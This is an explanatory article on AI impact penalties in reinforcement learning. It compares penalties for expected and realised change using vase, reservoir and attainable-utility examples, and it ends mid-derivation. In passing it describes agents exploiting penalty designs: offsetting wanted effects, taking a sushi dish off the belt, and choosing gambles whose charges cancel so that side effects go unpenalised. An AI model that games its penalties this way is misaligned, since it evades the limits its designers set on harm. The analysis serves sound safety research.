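# Expected versus realised change in AI impact penalties when outcomes are random

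## What is an impact penalty, and where does chance enter it?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's task reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. It gives the agent a reason to choose the less disruptive of two ways to finish a task. Most work on these penalties is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. Chance enters because many actions have uncertain results. The designer can then penalise the agent for the change it risked or for the change that occurred, a distinction that would not arise if every action had one certain result.

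*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot is rewarded only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in the direct path, and the robot will probably knock it over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. The designer could add one, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such thing beforehand. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption elsewhere.

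An impact penalty therefore penalises change as such, whether good or bad. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of things may already reflect what people want. But there are exceptions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that if the system running a chemical plant found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, an impact penalty would discourage that too.

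An agent also has to make some changes to do its task. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has written several of the main papers in this area, defined a side effect as an impact that the agent does not need for its objective. Breaking a vase is a side effect if the robot could have walked round it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not.

### Reward minus penalty

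The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions. At each time step the agent observes the state and chooses an action. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and they depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent did. One action, the no-op, has a special role. It does nothing for one time step, as though someone had switched the agent off.

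In this setting Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the following total reward at each time step t:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The designer compares sₜ₊₁ with a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d gives the distance between these two states, and β sets the penalty per unit of deviation.

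Weighing the penalty against the reward separates side effects from intended effects. Going round the vase takes the robot only a little more time, so a modest β makes the detour worthwhile. The same β leaves the other robot free to break eggs, because the omelette is worth much more than the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette however large its reward. Armstrong and Levinstein had already used a formula of the same shape, U = u − μR, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They capped the task utility u but not the penalty R, so that a large enough impact would always outweigh success at the task.

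Choosing β is difficult because side effects return if it is too low and the agent does nothing if it is too high. Lindner and colleagues add that a designer who starts high and lowers β in fixed steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment on this trade-off in which language-model agents received requests for favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced how often agents granted favours, from 77.5% to 70.5%. However, the designers had named the harm to be penalised, which is much easier than specifying change in general.

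### Change compared with what?

Three baselines recur in the literature. The starting-state baseline is the world as it began. It works well when only the agent changes the world, but badly otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With this baseline and two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the penalty would have counted the customer eating the sushi as a change.

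The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. It can still gain by offsetting, which means undoing a wanted effect so that the world looks as if the agent had not acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. With this baseline, the agent is penalised only once for each change and is not penalised for a no-op. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it for those two reasons.

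Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that each choice of baseline involves an assumption about how the world comes to suit the people in it. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world already suited them when the agent arrived. One who uses inaction assumes that processes already under way will bring about a suitable state, and one who uses stepwise inaction assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Inaction can also be harmful. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and an agent whose baseline is a crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

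The designer chooses the deviation measure, d, separately. The simplest measures add up differences in a list of features, such as the number of intact vases. Others compare which states the agent could still reach from each state, or its attainable utility, meaning the most reward it could still obtain from there under a given reward function. The choice can change the agent's behaviour considerably. If d measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline, the first broken vase brings it to its maximum, and breaking ninety-nine more adds no penalty. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents states and measures the distance between them.

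### Displacement and path

Suppose a robot pushes a box three metres away from a wall, one metre per step, and then pushes it back the same way. A displacement measure depends only on how far the world is from a fixed reference, here the starting state, so it is zero at the end. A path-based measure adds up the changes made at each step, including those later reversed, so it is six.

A penalty can be applied step by step without being path-based. *All's Well That Ends Well* presents a family of "distance-impact penalties" with a proof that their size depends only on the agent's final impact. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe how a penalty can have this property if each step's penalty is the new distance from the baseline minus the old one. Ignoring the discount that such formulas apply to later steps, the robot's penalty rises by 1 for each of the three outward pushes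 and falls by 1 for each of the three return pushes, so the total is zero.

The formula of Krakovna and colleagues behaves differently again. If the deviation measure d is distance in metres and the baseline is the starting state, the penalties after the six pushes are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 9. Each penalty measures displacement, but the total also grows with the time the box spends away from the wall. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, each push adds 1 in either direction and nothing is added while the box stands still, so the total is 6, the same as the path-based figure. These totals, calculated here from the published formula, show that the baseline can determine whether a penalty tracks displacement or path even when d stays the same.

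### Where chance comes in

So far every quantity has had a single value. In a random world, chance can enter the penalty at three points.

The most obvious source of chance is the outcome of the action. When the robot squeezes past the vase, its elbow sometimes hits the vase and sometimes doesn't. The state and the action are the same in both cases, but the next state differs, so d differs too. Lindner and colleagues define d as the deviation of the "realized state" from the baseline, which makes the penalty depend on luck as well as on the choice of action.

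The baseline can also be random, because what would have happened without the agent depends on chance whenever other things in the world do. Naiff and Goel therefore treat the inaction baseline as a random variable. A baseline that is a single known starting state is not random, since that state has already occurred. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would usually still be standing. The designer must then decide whether to compare the agent's world with one particular version of events or with some average of them, and Krakovna conceded on AXRP that the random case "gets a bit messy". Lindner and colleagues describe the baseline as a state, though the expression they write for it is a probability distribution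 over states, and that expression alone does not specify whether to draw one state from the distribution or use all of it.

Chance enters a third time when the penalty has to account for delayed effects, which are common. If the agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the stepwise inaction baseline already includes the vase on the moving belt, so the penalty misses the break. To catch such effects, designers use inaction rollouts. They simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more, once from the present state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures. In a random world, each simulation can turn out in many ways.

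Measures of what the agent could still do also depend on the future, even without rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state as an average over the number of steps the agent might need to get there, with later arrivals counting for less. If later arrivals count in full, reachability is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting there. A penalty can therefore depend both on a random outcome that has already happened and on a forecast of outcomes still to come. Suppose a robot nudges a vase, which happens to land on a ledge and now has a 20% chance of falling. The penalty can depend on where the vase landed and on that 20% chance.

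### Expected and realised charges

A realised charge is a penalty computed from the outcome that occurred. Economists would call it ex post. An expected charge, or ex ante charge, is a penalty computed before the outcome is known, from the probabilities of the possible outcomes. For an action a in state s, with a baseline b that is certain, the commonest version is

Σ p(z | s, a) · d(z; b)

where the sum runs over every possible next state z. The designer measures the change in each possible outcome, weights it by that outcome's probability, and adds the results. The same action in the same state then always costs the same. A realised charge can vary from one attempt to the next, but nobody needs to know the probabilities to compute it; an observation of what happened and a baseline are enough.

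"Expected change" has a second meaning. The version above is the expected size of change. The alternative, change in expectation, averages the possible outcomes first and then measures how far that average is from the baseline. If an action shifts a box one metre to the left or one metre to the right with equal probability, the expected size of change is one metre, but the change in expectation is zero because the box's average position is where it started. Naiff and Goel give an example of expected size of change, the expected value of the largest difference across a list of features. They contrast it with proposals that leave the impact measure itself random, which amounts to penalising the realised change.

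### Ten vases

We can compare the penalties using an example in which a robot has to cross a room containing ten vases by one of two routes. The long route always breaks exactly one vase. The short route has a 10% chance of breaking all ten and otherwise breaks none. The deviation measure is the number of broken vases, and for now the robot gets no extra reward for arriving sooner.

The example leaves out the other complications, and only the outcome of the short route is random. All ten vases start intact, and they would have stayed intact had the robot done nothing, because nothing else in the room moves. The three baselines are therefore the same if each crossing counts as a single action. Vases can break but never mend, so displacement and path-based measures agree on the damage from a crossing, and the expected size of the change equals the size of the expected change.

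Expected damage on the long route is 1 × 1 = 1 vase. On the short route it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0, which is also 1. At a price of β per vase, the charges are:

| Route | What happens | Probability | Expected charge | Realised charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | One vase breaks | 100% | β | β |
| Short | No vase breaks | 90% | β | 0 |
| Short | All ten vases break | 10% | β | 10β |

If someone replaced the broken vases after every crossing, a hundred trips by the long route would break exactly a hundred vases. A hundred trips by the short route would also break about a hundred, but they would break ten at a time, and roughly ninety of the trips would break none.

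## When do expected and realised charges lead to the same behaviour?

An agent that maximises its expected total reward behaves the same way under either charge, provided that both charges measure the same change and the expected charge uses the right probabilities. In the ten-vase example, the average charge is β for both routes under either rule. The equivalence also holds in longer tasks in which later choices depend on earlier random outcomes.

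The usual goal in reinforcement learning is to maximise expected total reward. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* even proposes the "reward hypothesis", that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal.

### The proof

For any policy (a rule for choosing actions), let Cₜ = β · d(sₜ₊₁; b) be the realised charge at step t, where the baseline b is known when the agent acts. Let c(s, a) = β · Σ p(z | s, a) · d(z; b) be the expected charge for taking action a in state s.

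1. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another. The policy's expected total reward is therefore its expected task reward minus E[C₀] + E[C₁] + E[C₂] and so on, where E means the average over everything that could happen. The task reward is the same under both rules, so only the charges need comparing, one step at a time.
2. Sort everything that could happen by the state and action at step t. Within the group where the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is z with probability p(z | s, a), whatever happened earlier. The average realised charge in that group is therefore c(s, a).
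3. Weight each group by its probability under the policy and add up. This gives E[Cₜ] = E[c(sₜ, aₜ)], which is an instance of the law of total expectation: the average of the group averages is the overall average.
4. Add the steps together again. The policy has the same expected total reward under both rules. Since this is true of every policy, the same policies are best.

Discounting doesn't change the result, because it multiplies both charges at a time step by the same factor. If the baseline depends on earlier events, the groups in step 2 have to be whole histories instead of single states, but the argument is otherwise the same.

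Textbooks routinely rely on this result. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, note that when the criterion is expected reward, one can replace a reward that depends on the next state with the action's mean reward. In an example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot earns one unit of reward for each drinks can it collects, and the table of rewards lists the expected number of cans. Neither text discusses impact penalties, but the proof above extends the result to them.

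On a return trip, expected and realised charges can agree on average even when they differ in almost every other way. Suppose the robot goes out by the short route and comes back by the long one, and nobody replaces the vases in between. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, each crossing adds a charge only for the vases it newly breaks, so if all ten broke on the way out, the way back adds no charge.

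| On the way out | Probability | Total realised charge | Total expected charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten vases break | 10% | 10β + 0 = 10β | β + 0 = β |
| No vase breaks | 90% | 0 + β = β | β + β = 2β |
| Average | | 1.9β | 1.9β |

The expected charge is lower on the trips that end in disaster, which looks perverse. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the robot has to choose its outward route before it knows whether the trip will end in disaster.

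### What the proof assumes

Each condition in the table below is necessary in general. The examples use the short route at a price of 1 per vase.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent maximises expected total reward | A risk-averse agent avoids the short route under realised charges but is indifferent between the routes under expected charges. |
| Charges are additive and linear | If the designer squares each charge before subtracting it, the short route costs 10 on average under realised charges and 1 under expected charges. |
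| There is no cap or threshold | If no single charge can exceed 5, the short route costs 0.5 on average under realised charges and 1 under expected charges. |
| The probabilities are correct | If the robot's model puts the chance of an accident at 5%, the expected charge is 0.5, but realised charges still average 1. |
| Both charges compare the same two things | If one uses the starting state as its baseline and the other uses inaction, they differ whenever something else changes the room. |

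The linearity condition applies to how the charge enters the total reward, so the deviation measure d can take any form. If d is the square of the number of broken vases, the short route has an average charge of 0.1 × 100 = 10 under both rules, because the expected-charge rule squares the damage in each outcome before averaging. The two rules can lead to different behaviour only when the designer squares or caps the charge after averaging.

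The first condition is that the agent is risk-neutral, which is easy to overlook because it concerns the agent and not the penalty. Puterman and Chan describe a choice between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. A risk-neutral decision maker is indifferent, a risk-averse one takes the certain $100, and a risk-seeking one takes the gamble. Replacing the gamble with its average reward would make the two options identical for all three. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep the random rewards in their model, although they note that mean rewards are enough in the standard case.

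Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, give an example where the equivalence holds for one goal and fails for another. A shop with room for two units of a product trades for two periods. Each unit sells for 8, an order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, and customers want zero, one or two units with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The shop's reward depends on sales, which it doesn't know when it orders. Ma and Yu replaced this reward with its mean for each combination of stock and order. The policy with the highest expected total reward was still to order two units when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise.

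They then changed the goal to reaching a total of at least 9. The highest probability of doing so was 0.3125 with the actual rewards but only 0.1875 with the averaged ones, and the best policies differed too. Suppose the shop orders two units and sells one in the first period. It has then broken even, and selling the remaining unit would bring the total only to 8. With the actual rewards, it should order another unit and hope to sell both. With the averaged rewards, no order can get it to 9.

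Some objectives penalise risk directly. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) studies agents that maximise expected total reward minus a multiple of its mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the total and its mean. Under realised charges, this deviation is 1.8β for a single crossing by the short route and zero for the long route. Under expected charges it is zero for both, so a designer who wants a cautious agent may find that averaging has removed the risk the agent was meant to avoid.

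The designer also cannot always restore the caution by rewriting the reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that for any ordinary reward function, some policy that ignores the past maximises the expected total, whereas some risk-sensitive objectives may need a policy that takes the past into account.

*State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) instead enlarges the state to record the last transition and the reward it produced, which the agent then receives one step later. This makes the reward depend only on the current state while preserving its full distribution. A charge written in terms of the current state alone may therefore be a realised charge for the previous step rather than an expected charge.

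### Two meanings of "expected change"

The proof covers the expected size of change but not change in expectation, which averages the outcomes before measuring anything.

Suppose an action raises or lowers the water in a reservoir by 10 centimetres, with equal probability. The realised change is 10 either way, so the expected size of change is also 10, but the change in expectation is 0. An agent charged for either the realised change or the expected size of change would give up as much as 10β of task reward to avoid this action, while an agent charged for the change in expectation would give up nothing.

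Jensen's inequality gives the general relation. A deviation measure is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Distance is convex, and so is distance squared. For any convex measure, the change in expectation is never larger than the expected size of change:

d(E[X]; b) ≤ E[d(X; b)]

Here X is the uncertain quantity, such as the water level after the action, and m is its average. The inequality holds because d is convex, so some straight line touches its graph at m and lies on or below it everywhere else. If the line has slope k, then d(x; b) ≥ d(m; b) + k(x − m) for every possible value x. The average of x − m is zero, so averaging both sides over the outcomes shows that the average of d(X; b) is at least d(m; b).

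The size of the gap depends on the outcomes. If the water is equally likely to rise by 10 or stay put, the expected size of the change and the size of the expected change are both 5, because distance is linear when all the possible changes go in the same direction. If it is equally likely to rise by 10 or fall by 2, the first is 6 and the second is 4. For the vases, counting the broken ones gives no gap, but squaring the count does. On the short route, the expected squared count is 10, while the square of the expected count is 1.

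Krakovna and colleagues summarise differences in value either by their absolute size or by a truncated difference, which counts only decreases. Both functions are convex. If only a fall in the reservoir counts, the expected size of change is 5 and the change in expectation is still 0.

Without convexity the inequality can reverse. Suppose d is 1 if any vase is broken and 0 otherwise. On the short route the expected size of change is 0.1, because vases break on only a tenth of the trips. But the average number of broken vases is 1, so a designer who averages before applying the measure gets a change in expectation of 1. Averaging first also requires a quantity that can be averaged, such as a water level or a count of vases, because the average of a room with an intact vase and a room with a broken one is not a possible room.

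Averaging before measuring change can help when the environment changes at random. Some patterns in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark for side effects, change at random all the time, so two snapshots can look quite different even if the agent has done nothing. The benchmark's measure averages the density of each type of cell at each position over many sampled states. It then finds the least movement that would turn one of these average maps into another, with an extra penalty for cells added or removed. Averaging removes most of the random difference. With samples of 1,000 states, the deviation in random settings is roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. However, averaging also cancels real changes in opposite directions.

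*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a penalty called attainable utility preservation. This penalty also averages over the possible outcomes first, because it compares expected future rewards before the outcome is known.

Part of the apparent dispute between ex ante and ex post penalties is therefore about when to average. The objection that an expected charge lets an agent flood or drain the reservoir without penalty is fair for change in expectation, but not for an expected charge that measures the size of each possible change before averaging. Computing the charge afterwards does not guarantee that opposite changes will count. An auditor who averaged the water level over a hundred past uses of the reservoir, and only then compared it with the baseline, would find almost no change.

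### Noise in learning

The proof compares true averages, but a learning agent has to estimate them from experience. An expected charge gives the robot the right figure for the short route, β, on its first trip. Realised charges have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3β, so a single trip gives a poor estimate of it. There is a 35% chance that the robot breaks nothing in its first ten trips, and the short route will then seem to carry no charge. The robot needs about 900 trips to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.1β.

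Many learning algorithms move the old estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result instead of taking a plain average. If that fraction is a tenth, the robot's estimate of the penalty for the short route keeps varying around β, with a standard deviation of about 0.7β. The robot can therefore switch routes repeatedly even though the room and the penalty rule stay the same.

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a remedy that does not require known probabilities. Their agents learned to predict the average reward and used that prediction instead of the reward they had just received. On four simulated robot-control tasks with heavy random noise added to the reward, this improved performance by 25% to 494% over the better of two standard methods. Without added noise, it made performance 2% to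 13% worse, presumably because the prediction added its own errors and there was no noise to remove. These experiments support the general mechanism, but they are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for an impact penalty, because the noise was artificial and the tasks themselves were deterministic.

Romoff and colleagues also prove, for a simple version of their method, that using the average reward cannot increase the variance of a learning update as long as a step's reward and the value of the next state do not tend to move in opposite directions. Impact penalties can violate this condition, because damage done now may leave less to damage later. The violation is harmless on the robot's return trip, where the standard deviation of the total charge is 2.7β with realised charges and 0.3β with expected ones. But suppose a two-step job is certain to break exactly one vase, and is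 equally likely to break it at either step. The realised charges always add up to β. The expected charge is 0.5β at the first step, then zero at the second if the vase has already broken and β if it has not. The total is either 0.5β or 1.5β, so the expected charge is noisier in this case.

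## Which kind of charge do the published measures make?

Relative reachability produces a realised charge, because it depends on the state the agent reached. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) produces an expected charge, but it averages the outcomes before measuring the change, so gains and losses can cancel. The oldest measure compares probabilities and does not depend on which outcome occurs.

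An agent that maximises expected total reward responds to a charge for the realised change as it would to a charge for the expected size of the change. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether a measure averages over outcomes before or after taking the difference from the baseline.

| Measure | What the charge depends on | Can opposite changes cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | Forecasts with the AI on and off | No, if a listed quantity records them |
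| Relative reachability | The state reached | No |
| Attainable utility, defined on states | The state reached | No |
| Attainable utility, defined on actions (AUP) | The state and the action, before the outcome | Yes |
| Future-task reward | The state reached and a baseline state | Sometimes |

### Probabilities with the AI on and off

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* considers an AI that may be far more capable than its designers. The paper's measure compares the world if the AI is on (event X) with the world if it is off (¬X). The comparison only makes sense if both events are possible, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

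No two futures match atom for atom, so the designer first groups similar futures together, a step known as coarse-graining. The designer chooses millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if every quantity has the same value in both. If V(w) is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

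R = max |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all worlds w. This is the largest amount by which switching on the AI changes the probability of any one cell.

The AI works out R from its own forecasts, so nobody has to measure the quantities. Armstrong and Levinstein chose an ex ante measure on purpose. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. A realised charge would count the change of winner, but they argue that it should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. They also see the AI's limited foresight as an advantage. If the AI can't predict something precisely, its two probabilities are likely to be close, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate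 ones. The drawback is that an AI with a poor model of the world will also set its penalty too low for damage it fails to foresee.

Comparing probabilities can reveal a change that comparing averages misses. Suppose the reservoir's water level is the only listed quantity, and switching on the AI raises or lowers it by 10 centimetres with equal probability. The expected level stays the same, but the probability of the original level drops from 1 to 0, so R is 1, its highest possible value.

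However, R does not depend on how large a change is. In the ten-vase example, the long route always takes the room out of its original cell, so R is 1. The short route does so only 10% of the time, so R is 0.1. The robot would therefore prefer the short route, even if a thousand vases were at risk.

A noisy world weakens the measure further. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall in any of a million cells if the AI is off, and turning the AI on moves it to a million entirely different cells. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero. These calculations follow from the published formula but are not in the paper. Adding up the changes across cells would fix the problem caused by noise, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum.

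Another of their proposals compares expected utilities, for a large set of utility functions and of known facts:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is a utility function and S is a set of facts about the world. For any one choice of u′ and S, opposite changes cancel. But the maximum also runs over sets of facts, which can prevent the cancellation. Suppose the AI opens a sluice that raises the reservoir in wet weather and lowers it in dry weather. If "it rained" is among the facts, comparing X with ¬X on rainy days shows a rise. This works only if the designer includes the right facts.

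### Relative reachability

Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s is the state the agent is in, s′ is the baseline, the sum runs over all |S| states y, and R(s; y) is the reachability of y from s. The total reward subtracts this deviation for the state that followed the action, so the charge depends on how the action turned out, even though each reachability is itself a forecast.

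Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. Once one vase breaks, the agent can reach only two, so the average loss is 1/2. By the same formula, breaking both gives a loss of 3/4.

If an action breaks both vases half the time and otherwise breaks neither, the realised charge is 3/4 or 0, which averages 3/8. Averaging the reachabilities first also gives 3/8, because the reachability of three of the four states falls from 1 to 1/2. The order of averaging doesn't matter for pure damage of this kind, because no state becomes easier to reach and so no gains cancel the losses.

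The choice between expected and realised change matters when chance can also open up options. For example, an agent may have a key to a locked room that is equally likely to turn or snap. With no discount for arriving later, the room's reachability is 1/2 before the agent tries the key. Afterwards it is 1 or 0, which still averages 1/2. But relative reachability bases its penalty on the state the agent actually reaches. The loss is 0 if the door opens and 1/2 if the key snaps, so the average loss is 1/4. The measure therefore penalises the agent for finding out whether the key works, even though trying it is the only way into the room.

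The literature is inconsistent on whether the charge is for expected or realised change. In the paper that introduced AUP, Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability with a starting-state baseline as a comparison between initial reachability and "expected reachability after the agent acts". Under that description, trying the key would incur no charge. Krakovna and colleagues' formula for total reward fits the realised reading better, because it contains the next state itself.

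Krakovna and colleagues' code does not settle the question, because their method, as they note, "assumes a deterministic environment". The program starts by treating each state as reachable only from itself. Whenever the agent moves from one state to another, it updates the shortest paths that the move makes possible. If the key turned once, the program would record the room as reachable from then on, as though the key always worked. A later agent whose key snapped would incur a loss close to 1 for that room instead of 1/2.

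The same assumption limited one of their experiments. Their shortcut for calculating inaction rollouts works only if each state has a single successor when the agent does nothing. This was not true in a test with an off switch, so they reported no results there for the stepwise inaction baseline.

### Attainable utility on states and on actions

Relative reachability counts every state equally. Attainable utility instead uses a list of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that the designer supplies only to measure change. The literature contains two versions of the measure. Krakovna and colleagues define theirs on states:

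d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

Here N is the number of auxiliary goals and Vᵢ(s) is the attainable utility of goal i from state s. In the original version, Turner and colleagues define the penalty on a state and an action:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect for goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues goal i as well as it can. The agent's reward is R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. SCALE is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, no-op), so the penalty is measured as a fraction of the total reward the agent could expect across the goals if it did nothing first.

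The two versions measure essentially the same thing when every action has one certain result, but they can differ when results are random. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, doing nothing leaves its attainable utility at 10, and an action leaves it at 20 or 0 with equal probability. The state version gives a penalty of 10 either way, because 20 and 0 are both 10 away from the baseline of doing nothing. The action version averages 20 and 0 before comparing them with the baseline. The average is 10, so the penalty is zero.

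Apart from discounting and any reward received at the current step, the two average charges for a goal are

State version: Σ p(z | s, a) · |V(z) − V(b)|

Action version: |Σ p(z | s, a) · V(z) − V(b)|

where z is a possible next state and b is the state after a no-op. The state version measures the expected size of change and the action version measures the change in expectation. By Jensen's inequality, the action version can never be the larger of the two. They are equal when every possible outcome lies on the same side of the baseline, as the table shows for a baseline of 10 and outcomes with equal probability.

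| Attainable utility after the action | State version, on average | Action version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 or 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 20 or 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 or 0 | 5 | 5 |

The difference can be large enough to change what an agent does. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 by default and gave a reward of 1 for completing the task. With a SCALE of 10, the state version would subtract 0.67 for the 20-or-0 gamble, about two-thirds of the task's reward, and the action version would subtract nothing.

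These figures assume that the agent knows the true Q-values. In practice it has to learn them, and the learning rule determines whether it averages the outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that their method converges if the learning rate, the weight given to each new result, shrinks suitably over time. In their experiments they set it to 1, so each new result replaced the previous estimate. That works when an action always has the same result. With the 20-or-0 gamble, however, the estimate would jump between 20 and 0 and never settle at 10. The agent would then incur a charge of 10 each time, as in the state version, but the charge would reflect the previous outcome.

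Two recent papers also use the action version. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action but replaces the Q-values with any scores the designer chooses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* counts only decreases:

(1/N) Σ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op))|

Its learning rule, unusually, replaces an estimate only when the new result is higher, so in a random world the agent would keep the value of the best outcome it had seen. If the gamble yielded 20 even once, the agent would value it at 20 from then on, and the penalty would be zero however rarely the gamble succeeded. Krakovna and colleagues update their attainable utilities in a similar way.

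### Does a long list of goals prevent cancellation?

The 20-or-0 example has only one auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, with randomly generated reward functions, and found that five were enough to avoid side effects. The action version takes the absolute value of each goal's change before adding them up, so a gain for one goal can't offset a loss for another. The charge is zero only if the gains and losses for every goal balance across the outcomes.

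When a measure uses attainable utility, the changes from different random outcomes often cannot cancel out. Suppose a box in the middle of a room will jam against the left or right wall, with equal probability, if the agent pushes it. The box's average position doesn't change. Let the auxiliary goals be to have the box at the left wall, at the right wall or in the middle, each worth 1 and each attainable before the push. After the push, their expected values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The penalty in the action version is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, and the penalty in the state version is also 2 wherever the box ends up. Attainable utility reflects the options the agent has lost, and neither outcome here gives it a new one.

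Gains and losses are more likely to cancel when the gamble involves something useful for almost any goal. Suppose a robot has ten hours of battery power and tries a faulty charger, which is equally likely to double this or drain the battery completely. If what the robot can achieve for each goal is proportional to its remaining hours, every goal has the same expected value as before. The action version's penalty is then zero, however many auxiliary goals there are. Turner and colleagues take the success of using only five random goals as evidence that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. That correlation helps in detecting side effects, but it also makes such cancellation more likely.

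A varied list of goals still helps. For a goal that needs only five hours of power, the extra ten hours add no value. Its attainable utility is 5 before the gamble and either 5 or 0 afterwards, so its expected value falls to 2.5 and the action version charges the difference, which is also 2.5.

The action version's charge depends on the number of possible outcomes as well as the number of goals. Suppose each outcome raises or lowers the attainable utility of each of 30 goals by 1, independently and with equal probability. The state version always charges 30. With two equally likely outcomes, the action version charges about 15 on average, because the changes cancel for roughly half the goals. With a hundred equally likely outcomes, it charges only about 2.4. This model is simple, and real side effects probably lower attainable utility more often than they raise it, but it suggests that an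 action with many different possible outcomes could receive a small charge even when the list of goals is long.

### The case for a free gamble

There is a serious argument for a zero charge on the 20-or-0 gamble. Suppose a restaurant's next customer is equally likely to order any of 20 dishes, and the restaurant can cook 10 of them, so it has a 50% chance of being able to fill the order. If it swaps its ingredients for an even chance of being able to cook all 20 dishes or none, its chance is still 50%. If filling the order is all that matters, the swap has done no harm.

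Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, develop this idea into a model in which an agent learns its true objective only after a delay. At first it knows only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At some random time t, a person tells it the correct one, and it then pursues that objective as well as it can. Until t, the best policy is the one that maximises

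E[Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ)]

where the sum runs over the steps before t, γ is the discount factor, R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, and V̄(sₜ) is the average attainable utility when the correction arrives. The agent has to balance its reward now against its ability to do well later. Only the expected value of V̄ matters, so a certain 10 is worth exactly as much as an even chance of 20 or 0.

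If there is a fixed probability p of correction at each step, the problem has the form of a reward with an impact penalty:

R̄(sᵢ) − (p / (1 − p)) · (E[V̄(bᵢ)] − V̄(sᵢ))

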